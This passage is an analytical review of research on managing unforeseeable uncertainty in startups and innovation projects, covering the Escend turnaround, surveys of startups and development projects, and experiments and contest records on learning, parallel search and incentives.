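Two discoveries changed Escend's strategy over the following year. The components market was becoming global, so Escend had to redesign its product to handle several languages and currencies. Manufacturers were also moving their sales from reps to distributors, partly because they couldn't follow an order through the chain of companies or make sure they received full payment. Escend therefore had to add functions for distributors, which it planned to launch in January 2005. It also tried to merge with a startup whose software complemented its own, but the startup's investors wanted to get out.

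Escend could afford to learn this way because of the planned cuts. At $650,000 a month, the $7 million would have lasted about 11 months, but it had to last 14, until Escend raised another $3 million in October 2004. The company entered Japan that December. By June 2005 more than 50 companies were considering its product, and Bailey handed over the chief executive's job. Loch and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the company was still successful.

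### What made the difference at Escend

According to Loch and colleagues, unk-unks appeared only in the first three areas of the table, as the diagnosis had suggested. If surprises were equally likely in all ten areas, two surprises would both fall in those three only 9 percent of the time. But the areas are not equally broad, and "customer need" and "industry readiness" cover almost anything that can happen in a market. If four out of five surprises at a startup concern customers, the industry or the product, two surprises would both fall in the first three areas 64 percent of the time, even without any skill in diagnosis. Loch and colleagues note that such areas are often the most uncertain.

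The failed merger also fits the diagnosis less neatly. Bailey had judged making the two products work together a foreseeable problem, but the deal collapsed because the other investors wanted to leave, a reason that does not clearly belong to any of the ten areas.

The same people made the diagnosis, managed the company and judged the result. Bailey was both chief executive and a coauthor, and her discussions with the academics may have affected the outcome. She had almost given up before making her recommendation, and the idea of unk-unks encouraged her to continue. The researchers took detailed notes during the turnaround, which reduces the risk that they adjusted the story afterward, but no independent person rated the ten areas before the surprises appeared.

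Bailey also changed so much at once that the benefit of the diagnosis is hard to isolate. A capable new chief executive who cut spending, replaced poor managers and fixed the software might have rescued the company without rating its uncertainties. Escend had already changed direction before she arrived. Between February 2000 and September 2001 it described itself first as a builder of online business communities, then as a system for connecting a whole industry, and then as a customer-management application, but these changes had not produced a viable business. Unlike the earlier management, Bailey's team wrote down its assumptions and asked people outside the company questions whose answers could prove them wrong.

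The measures of success are also fairly weak. The account gives the number of potential customers but not profits or returns to investors. Loch and colleagues cite a sample of 383 venture investments from 1969 to 1985 in which about a third lost some or all of the money, so it is not rare for a startup to survive and attract customers. They present Escend only as proof that a team can make such a diagnosis, and leave the question of whether doing so makes ventures more successful to later research.

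### Surprises that someone could have found

The management scholars Rita McGrath and Ian MacMillan had already developed a related method, discovery-driven planning, which starts from the profit the company needs and works backward. A startup that needs an annual profit of $3 million and expects to keep 15 percent of its revenue as profit must sell $20 million a year, or 100 subscriptions at $200,000 each. A founder with four customers can see from this calculation how many more sales the plan requires.

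The founder next lists the operations needed to serve 100 customers and checks whether an ordinary company could carry them out. Third, the founder compares each assumption, such as the price of $200,000, with experience elsewhere or with expert advice. Finally, the founder sets milestones at which the company will have removed enough risk to justify the next investment.

Loch and colleagues regard their method as complementary to discovery-driven planning, because a company in a very new market may know too little to work backward from a profit target. At Escend nobody could say what the product should do or who would pay for it, so any figure for price or market share would have been a guess. The two methods differ less in practice than in theory, though. The whiteboard at Escend was a list of assumptions to check, much like the third step of discovery-driven planning. Rating the problem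 areas showed Bailey where to start that list, and writing out the assumptions gave her specific questions to ask.

*A conceptual framework for tackling knowable unknown unknowns in project management* (Ramasesh and Browning, 2014) distinguishes surprises that nobody could have foreseen from those that the team could have discovered if it had looked. Escend had surprises of the second kind. The board did not know that the sales figures were almost entirely fictitious, but telephone records in the company's own offices revealed this, and employees told Bailey about other problems once she asked.

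Even the two discoveries that changed the strategy may have been knowable. Loch and colleagues say nobody could have anticipated them, but manufacturers that were shifting from reps to distributors presumably knew about the shift. The discoveries were unknown unknowns for Escend because its managers had not asked the right people. Interviews work well when other people already know what would surprise the team. They would have helped the engineers at Circored much less, since no customer or analyst could have told them how hot ore would behave in a plant that nobody had run before. To learn about surprises like that, a team has to build something and watch what happens.

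### Managing a learning project

Managers of ordinary projects plan the tasks, set targets and measure how much of the work is complete. These methods don't work well when a discovery can change the goal. De Meyer and colleagues advise managers of learning projects to start with an overall vision and plan only the first round of experiments in detail. The team should use each round to answer a major question, then plan the next one. Progress reports cover what the team has learned and which problem it should solve next. A team that has used 60 percent of its budget and ruled out its first market may be making good progress that a chart of finished tasks would not show.

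A learning project also needs a manager who can run experiments quickly and persuade people to accept ideas from outside the team, whereas an ordinary project needs a good planner who can spot and correct deviations. The manager of a learning project needs authority to change the plan, because opportunities pass while a committee debates them. After the layoffs at Escend, Bailey had the five remaining employees make decisions by consensus in daily and weekly meetings, and Loch and colleagues credit this with making them take responsibility.

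Frequent changes create a problem of their own in a complex project. One group's change forces a second group to change its part, which may force a third to do the same and eventually send the work back to the first. If each change causes an average of *r* further changes, the total number that follows from one initial change, including that change itself, is

1 + *r* + *r*<sup>2</sup> + … = 1/(1 − *r*), if *r* is less than 1

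At *r* = 0.5 this is only 2 changes, but at 0.9 it is 10, and at 1 or more the design may never settle. To lower *r*, De Meyer and colleagues recommend that groups accept slightly inferior components when this spares other groups a change. They also recommend that engineers share preliminary results, even at the risk of giving colleagues too much information, so that colleagues waste less time working from an obsolete design.

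Rewards are harder to design. If a manager punishes people for missing a target that a surprise has made irrelevant, the best people will avoid uncertain projects. De Meyer and colleagues suggest giving bonuses for good results without matching penalties for bad ones, and also rewarding the quality of the process, such as well-chosen experiments. This requires a supervisor who can tell a good experiment from a pointless one, since otherwise a team could collect rewards for staying busy. Researchers have since tested similar incentives in experiments.

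Learning can also be too narrow. According to *Managing unforeseeable uncertainty through learning*, a project that leaves out critical parts of the learning process can fail overall even if it succeeds technically. Engineers may fix every fault in a plant while investors lose patience or the market changes, so someone also has to keep asking about investors and the market.

### Why sponsors resist

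Sponsors often dislike this way of working, and they have some good reasons. To a board, a team that is learning can look much like one that is failing. Escend's previous chief executive also reported progress every month and promised that success was only a matter of time. A sponsor can more easily tell learning from failure by asking what the team believed at the last meeting, what it has found out since, and what it will do differently. Bailey gave the board this kind of account in October, when she said which belief had been wrong and when the board would receive a new plan.

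Contracts make projects harder to change. Under a lump-sum turnkey contract, a contractor promises to deliver a working facility for a fixed price and takes on the risk. The sponsor knows whom to hold responsible, but neither side can write a clause for a failure it has not foreseen. De Meyer and colleagues recommend supplementing the contract with shared ownership, procedures for renegotiation, long-term relationships and an agreed way to leave the project.

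Venture capitalists already use some of these tools. They release money in rounds and write contracts that let them redirect a startup when unexpected events occur. Even so, many moved toward safer projects. Loch and colleagues report that the share of venture capital going to seed- and startup-stage companies fell from 16.1 percent in early 1995 to 1.7 percent in late 2004, while the share going to later-stage companies more than doubled.

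Bailey hardly faced this resistance, because she was chairman, chief executive and also a partner in a major investor. Loch and colleagues say this combination of roles made the repeated changes possible. Most project managers have to persuade a sponsor who sees only part of the evidence, so they would probably find Escend's approach harder to copy than the table of ten areas suggests.

De Meyer and colleagues studied IhrPreis.de, a German startup. In 1999 its founders adopted the business model of the American company Priceline, in which customers name the price they are willing to pay. When the boom in consumer auctions faded in 2000, they developed software for industrial customers and a search engine that helped travel agents find airline tickets. One investor objected to the change, complaining that the founders had taken money for a sausage factory and were now building fighter planes.

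By the summer of 2001, the search engine was IhrPreis's most promising product. Then the travel business shrank, the company failed, and in 2002 it returned half of the invested money. The founders had noticed the change in their market and responded to it, and a case study that ended in the summer of 2001 would have made IhrPreis look like a success for learning. The published account of Escend ends at a similarly hopeful point.

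## Surveys of startups and development projects

Escend and IhrPreis both changed course when their markets surprised them, but Escend survived and IhrPreis failed. Two companies are too few to show which result is more common, so researchers have also surveyed larger groups of startups and projects.

### Startups in Shanghai

*Managing Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty in Startup Companies* (Sommer, Loch and Dong, 2009) used 58 startups in Shanghai to test the recommendations from the simulations. Each startup completed a ten-page questionnaire and a two-hour interview. According to Loch and colleagues, the researchers measured how much unforeseeable uncertainty and complexity each startup had faced, how much it had used planning, learning and selectionism, and how successful it had been. They then estimated how success varied with each response, given the startup's uncertainty and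 complexity. They measured everything after the events, including how unforeseeable the events had been.

| Unforeseeable uncertainty | Complexity | Recommended response | Result in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Planning | Planning was sufficient |
| High | Low | Learning | Learning had the highest potential |
| High | High | Parallel trials with late selection | Parallel trials were better, provided the startup could wait for true market results |
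| Low | High | Parallel trials | Not among the findings in the abstract |

The results agree with the theory in three of the four cells. In their abstract, Sommer and colleagues rank the responses but don't say how large the differences are. A manager would need to know this, because learning and parallel trials both cost more than planning, and a small gain in performance might not cover the extra cost.

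Few founders can afford to build several complete businesses side by side. Loch and colleagues point out that a startup can run smaller parallel trials, for example of several product configurations, user interfaces or marketing messages. The Shanghai results on selectionism therefore probably concern fairly cheap trials, and they offer little guidance on building two ironmaking plants.

The condition about waiting for market results also complicates the comparison. A startup that can keep several trials running until the market results are in may have more money than its rivals, or a product that is cheaper to make. Either advantage could improve its performance even if the parallel trials did not.

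The sample is small for a theory with four cells. If the 58 startups were evenly divided, each cell would hold 14 or 15 of them. Among 15 startups, the correlation between learning and success must be at least about 0.51 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the true correlation were 0.3, researchers would find a significant positive result less than one time in five, and any such result would overstate the correlation by at least 70 percent. A regression on all 58 startups uses the data more efficiently, but its estimate for complex and highly uncertain startups still depends mainly on the few startups of that kind.

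Earlier versions of the study had larger samples. Loch and colleagues reported 65 startups in 2006, and MBA Depot's *Mastering Unforeseeable Uncertainty in Startup Companies*, a notice of an earlier version, reports 62. Researchers often drop companies for harmless reasons such as incomplete answers, but a difference of seven startups is about half of an average cell.

Loch also helped write the theory and the simulation that the survey tested. Researchers outside his group have studied related questions in other industries, but none of the surveys below covers both learning and parallel trials.

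### Early contact with users

MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti (2001), in *Developing Products on "Internet Time"*, studied software projects from the early years of the World Wide Web. They chose an industry where uncertainty was obviously high instead of measuring the uncertainty of each project. The web had fewer than 200 servers in June 1993 and more than 200,000 by January 1997, and companies could hardly guess what people would want from it.

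The researchers approached 39 firms and received data on 29 completed projects from 17 of them. The sample includes versions 3.0 and 4.0 of both the Netscape and Microsoft browsers. By project managers' estimates, an average of 41 percent of the final product's functionality existed when customers first saw a prototype, 61 percent when the team first joined the parts into a working system, and 77 percent when customers received the first beta, a working but incomplete version. One team showed customers nothing until it had built 90 percent of the product, while another released a beta at 34 percent.

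To judge quality, MacCormack and colleagues recruited 14 reviewers from trade journals and websites. The reviewers scored each product from 1 to 7 against competing products, then saw the average scores and rated the products again. Average ratings from reviewers who knew a product well ranged from 3.5 to 5.5.

The timing of customer feedback, adjusted for project size, accounted for more than a third of the variation in quality. Projects that got their product to customers one standard deviation earlier than average scored about 0.3 points higher, a substantial difference on a scale where most products fell within half a point of the mean. The correlation was 0.62, but with only 29 projects, the data are compatible with any true value from about 0.3 to 0.8.

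Feedback from joining the parts accounted for only about 15 percent of the variation. MacCormack and colleagues explain that developers understood software fairly well but did not know what customers needed or how the product would behave in everyday use. Escend's surprises also came mostly from its customers and its industry. Technical tests would presumably have mattered more at Circored, because its customers already knew what iron briquettes were used for.

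Teams also made better products when they spent more of their effort on the overall structure of the software. A manager at the search company AltaVista said his designers put interfaces between the parts so that a change in one would not disturb the others, even though a more tightly integrated design would have been smaller and more efficient. Such a modular design helps with parallel trials and also makes trial-and-error learning easier, because a team can respond to a late discovery without redoing the whole product.

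The link between early feedback and quality may not be causal. A talented team is likely to have a working core early and a good product at the end, whether or not it acts on feedback. The researchers accounted for staff time and experience, but they could not measure talent. They also acknowledge that the same practices might help in stable industries, so their data can't show that early feedback is especially valuable when uncertainty is high.

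Testing that claim requires a sample with both predictable and unpredictable projects, such as the 72 computer projects in *Accelerating Adaptive Processes* (Eisenhardt and Tabrizi, 1995), a study of how companies develop products quickly. In its "compression" model, a company knows the steps in advance and fits them into less time. In its "experiential" model, the process itself is uncertain, so the company relies on prototypes, early customer reactions, and people who have worked on several generations of products.

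According to AcaWiki's summary of the study, *Accelerating adaptive processes*, 36 companies each supplied one major and one minor project. The companies completed a very long survey, and researchers visited each one to check the answers. Compression suited predictable products in mature industries, while the experiential approach suited unpredictable projects. This finding agrees with the low-complexity rows of the Shanghai table, and it comes from different researchers, a different industry and a larger sample.

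The agreement is only partial, because a project can be fast and still fail, for example by developing a product that nobody wants. The maturity of an industry is also a rough proxy for unforeseeable uncertainty. Engineers on a project in a young industry may know every factor that matters, and a company in a mature industry may be using an untested process, as the Circored partners did.

### Complexity in large projects

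Software products are easier to revise than tunnels. Floricel, Michela and Piperca (2016), in *Complexity, uncertainty-reduction strategies, and project performance*, surveyed people who had worked on 81 complex projects on five continents, including power plants, railroads, ports, water systems and mines. Respondents rated statements about their project on seven-point scales.

Six of the statements together describe something close to trial-and-error learning, which Floricel and colleagues call the production of new knowledge. One is that planning went through "several iterations that totally redefined the project". Others concern pilot projects, outside feedback and the expectation that early phases would change the plans for later ones. The most relevant outcome here is "completion performance", which combines cost, schedule, scope and whether the finished project met its specifications.

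On average, new knowledge had no reliable effect on completion, but the effect varied with the kind of complexity the project faced. The table shows the change in the completion score, in points, for a team that produced roughly one standard deviation more new knowledge. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the mean, with the other kinds of complexity at their average.

| Kind of complexity | Low | High |
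|---|---|---|
| Technical | −0.17 | 0.56 |
| Organizational | −0.17 | 0.56 |
| Market | −0.23 | 0.62 |
| Institutional (regulation and politics) | 0.62 | −0.23 |

The negative figures follow from the regression coefficients and are too small to distinguish from zero. The four positive figures are larger, but each is close to the usual threshold for significance or only moderately beyond it.

The first three rows seem to contradict the recommendation to use learning when complexity is low, but Floricel and colleagues define complexity more broadly than Loch and his coauthors. One of their statements about technical complexity mentions natural processes "affected by many invisible factors", and one of their two statements about market complexity concerns a market whose emergence and growth were still uncertain. Both descriptions resemble unforeseeable uncertainty, which the survey did not measure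 separately. Learning may have helped these projects because they had many interacting parts, because they faced unknown factors, or both. The researchers did not ask about parallel trials, so the survey can't show whether late selection would have done better.

In technically simple projects, teams that relied more on existing templates, data and rules had lower completion scores, by about 0.56 points per standard deviation. This result fits the theory less well, because the theory implies that past knowledge is most useful in such projects. However, using an old template is not quite the same as making a good plan, and the researchers neither predicted the result nor offered a firm explanation.

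De Meyer and colleagues warned that detailed contracts make a novel project harder to change. In the survey, teams that strictly divided responsibilities, wrote detailed specifications with penalties and demanded warranties had completion scores about half a point better. Such contracts were also associated with more innovative results, but mainly where market complexity was low. This advantage disappeared at high market complexity, which is consistent with the warning.

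These findings need confirmation from a larger sample. Floricel and colleagues considered 16 interactions between complexity and planning for each of four performance measures, 64 in all, and kept those that passed a lenient 10 percent significance threshold. Fifteen passed, whereas about 6 of 64 independent tests would pass by chance. Some of the 15 are therefore probably real, but the researchers dropped the weakest terms one by one, which lets through more false results than this comparison suggests. They describe the analysis as exploratory.

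### When learning does not help

New knowledge did not improve completion in the projects with high institutional complexity, where regulatory approval was critical or political opponents were likely to fight the project. A plausible reason is that other people have to agree to each change. Engineers who discover a better route for a railroad may have to reopen negotiations with every town along it, and the delay can cost more than the better route saves.

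*Entrepreneurial Strategy and Learning*, a Harvard dissertation (Peterson, 2025), suggests that learning can also fail to keep up with a product's complexity. In one of its studies, entrepreneurs launched a series of products and added features to each new one. The interactions among the parts grew faster than the entrepreneurs' ability to anticipate them, and their forecasts became less accurate.

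Arithmetic helps explain this. A product with 5 features has 10 pairs of features that might interact, while one with 10 features has 45. An entrepreneur who anticipated half of the pairs in the first product would miss 5. If experience then taught the entrepreneur to anticipate two-thirds of the pairs in the second product, they would still miss 15, three times as many.

Peterson also found that companies combining technologies or ideas in new ways had more trouble estimating how much time and money they would need. They were more likely to need bridge financing, a short-term injection of cash between planned rounds, and more likely to shut down. Such a company may run out of money before it can act on what it has learned.

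A third study in the dissertation concerns what Peterson calls a "mediocrity trap". Companies that launched lower-quality products received ambiguous feedback and persisted longer despite poor market results. Customers who reject a crude product may dislike the idea itself or only its execution.

Suppose a founder thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a market exists. A good product has an 80 percent chance of selling to a test customer if the market exists and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. After a failed sale, the founder should lower the probability that the market exists to about 18 percent. With a poor product, those chances of a sale might be 30 and 5 percent. A failed sale then lowers the probability that the market exists only to about 42 percent, so the founder has good reason to try again, and may do so many times.

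This complicates the advice to show customers a product as early as possible. MacCormack and colleagues stress that an early version must contain the essence of the product, even if most features are missing, so that customers have something to react to. The successful teams they studied released incomplete products, not products that worked badly. A team that can't yet build a convincing core may learn more from interviews, as Bailey did at Escend, than from a failed sale.

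### How answers given afterward can mislead

The four surveys differ in how the researchers judged uncertainty and in who decided whether a project had gone well.

| Survey | Sample | Evidence of uncertainty | Evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sommer and colleagues | 58 startups | Measured for each startup, after the events | Success, also measured afterward |
| Eisenhardt and Tabrizi | 72 computer projects | Inferred from how mature and predictable the product's industry was | Speed of development |
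| MacCormack and colleagues | 29 internet software projects | Assumed for the whole industry | Quality ratings by 14 outside reviewers |
| Floricel and colleagues | 81 complex projects | Respondents rated complexity instead | Ratings by the same respondents |

Failed projects are scarce in this kind of research. The studies by MacCormack and colleagues and by Floricel and colleagues included only completed projects, and people whose startup has closed are unlikely to fill in a ten-page questionnaire. In the survey of complex projects, fewer than 10 percent of the people contacted replied. Respondents gave their project an average of 5.8 out of 7 for meeting all its specified goals, but fewer than half of the large engineering projects in Miller and Lessard's study met most of their objectives. People whose projects succeeded may therefore have been more likely to reply.

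Leaving failed companies out of a survey can reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose 100 startups learn and 100 keep to a plan. Forty of the learners earn 10 each and 60 close with nothing, for an average of 4. Ninety of the planners earn 5 each and 10 close with nothing, for an average of 4.5. Planning is slightly better, but a researcher who surveys only the survivors finds that learners earn 10 and planners 5. The error would be smaller if the two responses carried similar risks of failure, but a response that repeatedly changes a company's goals may well be riskier.

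Another problem arises when one person describes both the project and its results, as in the survey of complex projects. A satisfied manager may rate everything highly. If general satisfaction accounts for a fifth of the variation in each of two ratings, the ratings will have a 0.2 correlation even when the things they describe are unrelated. In a sample of 72, which is about the number of projects with complete answers, that is almost statistically significant.

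Memory can bias survey answers more than mood does, because respondents know whether their project succeeded. Suppose 100 startups all change their plans partway through, and half succeed by luck. Of the 50 successful founders, 40 describe the change as learning. Only 20 of the 50 unsuccessful founders do, and the other 30 remember it as confusion or bad planning. A researcher will then find that 67 percent of the "learners" succeeded, compared with 25 percent of the others, although all the startups did the same thing.

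The Shanghai results are partly protected against this. If successful founders had just claimed to be good learners, learning would have looked valuable in every kind of startup, but planning was sufficient where uncertainty and complexity were both low. The results could still be biased if founders also misremember the uncertainty. Founders whose new plans worked may recall the original problem as unforeseeable, while those whose new plans failed may admit there were warning signs. Learning would then appear most successful in startups whose founders reported high unforeseeable uncertainty.

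The bias can also be in the opposite direction. One firm offered MacCormack and colleagues data on a project it considered successful and another it considered poorly executed. The reviewers gave the "successful" product the lower score, and it had used more resources relative to its complexity. Its team had kept to an optimized initial design, which was out of date by the time the product reached the market. The other team had continually changed its specification as competitors released new features, which looked like chaos to a senior manager. If founders in Shanghai judged their own companies in the same way, the survey would have understated the value of learning.

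Researchers can avoid part of this problem by using records made before anyone knew the result. In the study of successive products, Peterson compared the time entrepreneurs predicted with the time they took. Measuring this gap doesn't rely on anyone's memory of being surprised, though the gap alone can't show whether the cause was unforeseeable or merely overlooked.

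## Experiments and contest records

The founders in Shanghai chose their own responses and described them after they knew the results. In an experiment, researchers assign the response and record what people do as they work. Contest records closely resemble experimental data when the number of people working on a problem varies by chance.

### Searching separately or together

*How Do You Search for the Best Alternative?* (Sommer, Bendoly and Kavadias, 2020) compared groups whose members looked for a solution separately with groups that looked together. Svenja Sommer had also worked on the landscape simulation and the Shanghai survey. The survey's reported results have a gap for projects that are complex but have few unforeseen factors, which this experiment roughly fills.

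The participants, all graduate students, ran an imaginary lemonade stand on a computer. They set the price, lemon content and sugar content, and picked one of two colors and one of three locations. They knew the goal was profit but not how their choices affected it. Whenever they improved on their earlier attempts, a program posing as a market analyst sent an encouraging comment, but it never suggested what to try next.

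The researchers built three versions of the task, all with the same best strategy. The simple version had no local peaks where a search could get stuck, the medium version had one at each location, and the complex version had more than one at each location. The main experiment used 122 groups of two or three people. In about half of the groups, the members first worked at separate computers for 15 minutes, and the researchers counted the best solution any member found as the group's result. The other groups first shared one computer. Each group then switched to the other arrangement for another 15 minutes.

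Separate search corresponds to parallel trials. Joint search corresponds less closely to trial-and-error learning, because people in both arrangements learned from their attempts. The experiment therefore compares several independent learners with one shared effort that builds on the best solution so far. The table gives the differences in percentage points of the highest possible profit.

| Comparison | Simple | Medium | Complex |
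|---|---|---|---|
| Separate search minus joint search, first 15 minutes | −13 | +42 | +27 |
| Joint search after separate search, minus separate search alone | +18 | −10 | −21 |
| Separate search after joint search, minus separate search alone | +18 | −4 | +5 |

As the theory predicts, joint search did better in the simple version and separate search did better in the medium and complex versions. But the advantage of separate search did not grow further in the complex version. The results of joint search fell by about 50 points between the simple and medium versions and hardly any further, while those of separate search fell mainly in the complex version.

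The comparison holds people and time constant but not the number of tests. Members working separately tried about 116 solutions between them, while a group at one computer tried about 35. This is fair if people's time is the main constraint. At Circored, each attempted fix took days, so a manager would want to know how 35 separate tests compare with 35 joint ones.

The second row of the table is relevant to Lenfle's argument that managers can combine parallel trials. In the complex version, people who had searched separately did 21 points worse once they worked together, even though they had more time. The researchers scored each stage on its own, so a group had to enter its members' best solutions again, and many groups evidently did not. Nobody could see the profits, which made it hard to tell whose solution was best. Sommer, Bendoly and Kavadias suggest that some members kept their solutions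 to themselves or that others did not listen.

Dividing the work helped groups in the complex version. In a separate set of 56 groups, each member could at first change only one of the three numerical settings, along with the color and location. These groups later did 17 points better together than groups whose members had all searched freely. A likely reason is that each member had become the group's expert on one setting, so the others had reason to defer to them.

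The groups' difficulty also shows how much help the separate searchers got from the researchers, who knew the true profit of every solution and picked the most profitable one. A company has to make that choice itself, and with results this unclear it would lose part of the advantage shown in the first row.

### Pay and the freedom to fail

The lemonade stand came from an earlier experiment on pay, Ederer and Manso's *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), in which participants each ran a stand on their own for 20 periods. The experiment tested an idea similar to that of De Meyer and colleagues, who had advised companies to reward good results on uncertain projects without punishing bad ones.

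Each participant received a letter from the stand's previous manager, who had done well in the business district with expensive green lemonade that was high in lemon and low in sugar. The manager had never tried another location and warned that a new location might need a very different strategy. The best strategy was to sell cheap, sweet, pink lemonade at the school. Participants who moved there had to change at least two other settings substantially before they matched the old profits, so exploring was likely to cost money at first.

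The researchers randomly assigned participants to five pay schemes. The last column of the table leaves out people whose stand closed early.

| Pay | Participants | Choices outside the business district, periods 1–10 | Ended at the best location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half of the profits from periods 11–20 only | 47 | 82% | 80% |
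| The same, but the stand closes after period 10 if profits are low | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with a payment if the stand closes | 78 | 59% | 65% |

People with delayed profit sharing, who received a share of profits only from the second half, explored the most. They earned the stand an average of 111 units of experimental currency per period, compared with 102 under the fixed wage and 96 under ordinary profit sharing, although their own pay was lower on average. Early failure didn't reduce pay under the fixed wage either, but people had little reason to be careful, and only 55 percent of them kept proper records of what they had tried, compared with 82 percent under delayed profit sharing.

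The threat of closure removed most of the benefit. Participants could keep the stand open by following the old manager's advice, and many did. A payment worth $2.50 to anyone whose stand closed restored some exploration. The Circored managers worked under a similar threat, as do founders whose investors release money in rounds. An investor might reduce this effect by judging an early round on what the founders have learned, but Ederer and Manso tested only a closure rule based on profit.

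Participants might also have taken delayed profit sharing as a hint that exploring was worthwhile. To check this, the researchers showed another 70 participants both profit-sharing schemes and had them roll a die to determine which one they got. Of the 38 who got the delayed scheme, 69 percent still ended at the best location.

The researchers made exploring valuable by choosing payoffs so that fine-tuning the old strategy gained little and a much better one existed elsewhere. If the previous manager had already found the best location, the people who explored most would have earned least in the early periods. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pay changes how much people explore, but it can't show how much exploration a project needs.

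Huang, Jiang and Li (2025) registered a plan to replicate the experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. Their registry entry, last updated in March 2026, listed an end date of April 2026 and contained no results.

### Teaching founders to test their ideas

A laboratory session lasts about an hour, and the participants have little at stake. In *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024) followed real companies for up to 16 months. They combined the results of four randomized trials, two in Milan and one each in Turin and London, covering 759 firms in total. The first trial, with 116 firms, was published in 2020, and the other three repeated it in new settings.

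All the founders took a free training program. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups. Both had the same instructors and studied the same tools, including customer interviews, surveys and A/B tests (showing different customers different versions of something and comparing their responses). One group also learned to work like scientists. These founders had to explain why their business should create value, derive hypotheses that evidence could contradict, and design tests for them. Founders in the control group could use the tools however they liked.

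A London founder who sold consumer electronics believed that customers cared about solving a specific problem and found technical information distracting. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and others as ordinary products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

Research assistants phoned the founders about every four weeks and asked what had changed. They counted a change as major if it affected what the company offered or whom it served. The table shows the effect of the scientific training compared with the ordinary training.

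| Outcome | First trial (116 firms) | All four trials (759 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned the idea | +3.5 percentage points, not significant | +9.8 percentage points |
| Number of major changes | +0.26 | −0.05, not significant |
| Made exactly one major change | Too few repeated changes to estimate | +8.3 percentage points |
| Made more than two major changes | Too few repeated changes to estimate | −3.7 percentage points |
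| Revenue | +€10,799, not significant | +€6,999 |

In the first trial, trained founders made more major changes, but the later trials did not replicate this result. Across all four trials, trained founders were more likely to change direction once and less likely to change repeatedly. Camuffo and colleagues contrast this pattern with changing indefinitely by trial and error, and they argue that a theory helps founders start with their better ideas. The explanation is plausible, but they developed it after seeing the data. An earlier draft, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, covered the same 759 firms but summarized the result as trained founders making fewer changes.

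The revenue figure is fragile because a few firms earned most of the money. Average revenue was €15,754, and the highest was about €1.49 million. One firm of that size raises the average of a group of 380 by about €3,900, which is more than half of the estimated effect. The estimates were positive in all four trials, which is somewhat reassuring, but only the Turin estimate was statistically significant by itself.

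The researchers treat abandoning an idea sooner as an improvement, but it is one only if the idea was bad. The trained founders' higher revenue is consistent with the researchers' view, but nobody can observe what the abandoned companies would have earned. The training led about ten more founders in every 100 to quit. If one idea in 20 would eventually become a large success, ten ideas picked at random would include at least one such success about 40 percent of the time. Sixteen months is too short to find out whether founders were good at avoiding the mistake of abandoning such ideas.

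Both groups learned, which is the study's main limitation as evidence on the choice between learning and parallel trials. The study compares a disciplined way of learning with a looser one, and nobody had to follow a fixed plan or run several versions of a business side by side. The difference in discipline was also modest, since the training raised founders' scores for scientific reasoning by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 5.

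One advantage of the trials over the lemonade stand experiment is that real markets can surprise founders in ways the researchers never planned. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that the training made founders more aware that they might have left something out, but they did not measure this awareness directly. They recorded the changes founders made but did not establish whether anyone could have foreseen the causes.

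Independent confirmation is also limited. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one replication of the 2020 trial, the 2024 article by largely the same team. It lists none for the 2024 article, though according to that entry, a missing record does not mean that a finding failed to replicate.

### Contests with more or fewer entrants

Few experimenters have the resources to run thousands of parallel trials, but contest organizers routinely collect records of them. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) uses the records of TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests, for 645 problems from 2001 to 2007.

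Contestants had 75 minutes to write programs for three problems, and faster correct solutions earned more points. TopCoder divided the contestants into virtual rooms of at most 20 people, who competed with each other for prizes. Several rooms worked on the same problems at the same time, which gave the researchers 9,661 combinations of room and problem. The rooms differed in size because contestants did not arrive in multiples of 20 and some registrants did not show up. These reasons had little to do with the problems, so the researchers could compare larger and smaller rooms almost as if they had set the sizes at random. They also adjusted for the contestants' past ratings.

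Each additional contestant lowered the average score in a room by about five points, from a typical average of 283. This is probably because people make less effort when their chance of winning is smaller, though the researchers observed scores, not effort. A larger room also has more chances of an exceptional solution. If scores were normally distributed, going from 15 to 20 contestants would by itself raise the expected best score by about 0.13 standard deviations, but it would also lower everyone's score by about 25 points. The best score would therefore improve only if the standard deviation were above roughly 190 points. The actual threshold is different, because the scores were not normally distributed and the strongest performances fell by more than five points per added contestant.

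Given this calculation, more entrants should help most when results vary widely. Boudreau and colleagues measured a problem's uncertainty by counting how many of 16 areas of knowledge, such as geometry or graph theory, it drew on. About half of the problems needed only one area and had a fairly standard solution. In one of these, contestants calculated how many playing cards it takes to build a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table, and 82 percent of the 264 submissions were correct. Another problem, about passing and shooting in basketball, combined three areas, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it produced a program that passed the tests.

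Additional contestants raised the best score on the more uncertain problems, where they also discouraged other contestants less. On the less uncertain problems, the loss of effort outweighed the benefit of more attempts. This supports Nelson's case for parallel trials under uncertainty, but his calculations left out that the trials themselves may get worse as their number grows.

A company can't apply the result directly to its own projects. Nearly all the rooms had between 15 and 20 contestants, whereas a manager usually decides whether to use one team or perhaps four. TopCoder also did not have to pay most of the losers, who gave their time for practice, reputation and a chance at a prize. A company that employs its parallel teams pays for every attempt, but it can also keep up their effort by sharing the reward among them, as Pich and colleagues recommend.

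### Surprises that the experimenter already knows

TopCoder could score thousands of programs automatically because its staff had written hundreds of test cases for each problem. The lemonade stand had a formula for profit. In both settings, somebody knew what counted as success before the search began, and the lemonade sellers also had a complete list of the factors they could change. They faced complexity or foreseeable uncertainty. Sommer, Bendoly and Kavadias acknowledge that people in more extreme situations may not know the relevant factors or even the goal. They deliberately left out such situations so that they could measure performance clearly.

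One part of the TopCoder contests comes closer to an unk-unk. After the programming phase, contestants had 15 minutes to examine one another's programs and submit test cases they thought would make a rival's program fail. TopCoder added each successful case to the tests for everyone. A program could therefore fail on a condition its author had never considered, when it was too late to change it. Researchers could compare the leading program in each room before and after this phase to see how often early selection would have picked the wrong one. Even so, contestants knew that such challenges were coming, and the problem statement already determined the right answer.

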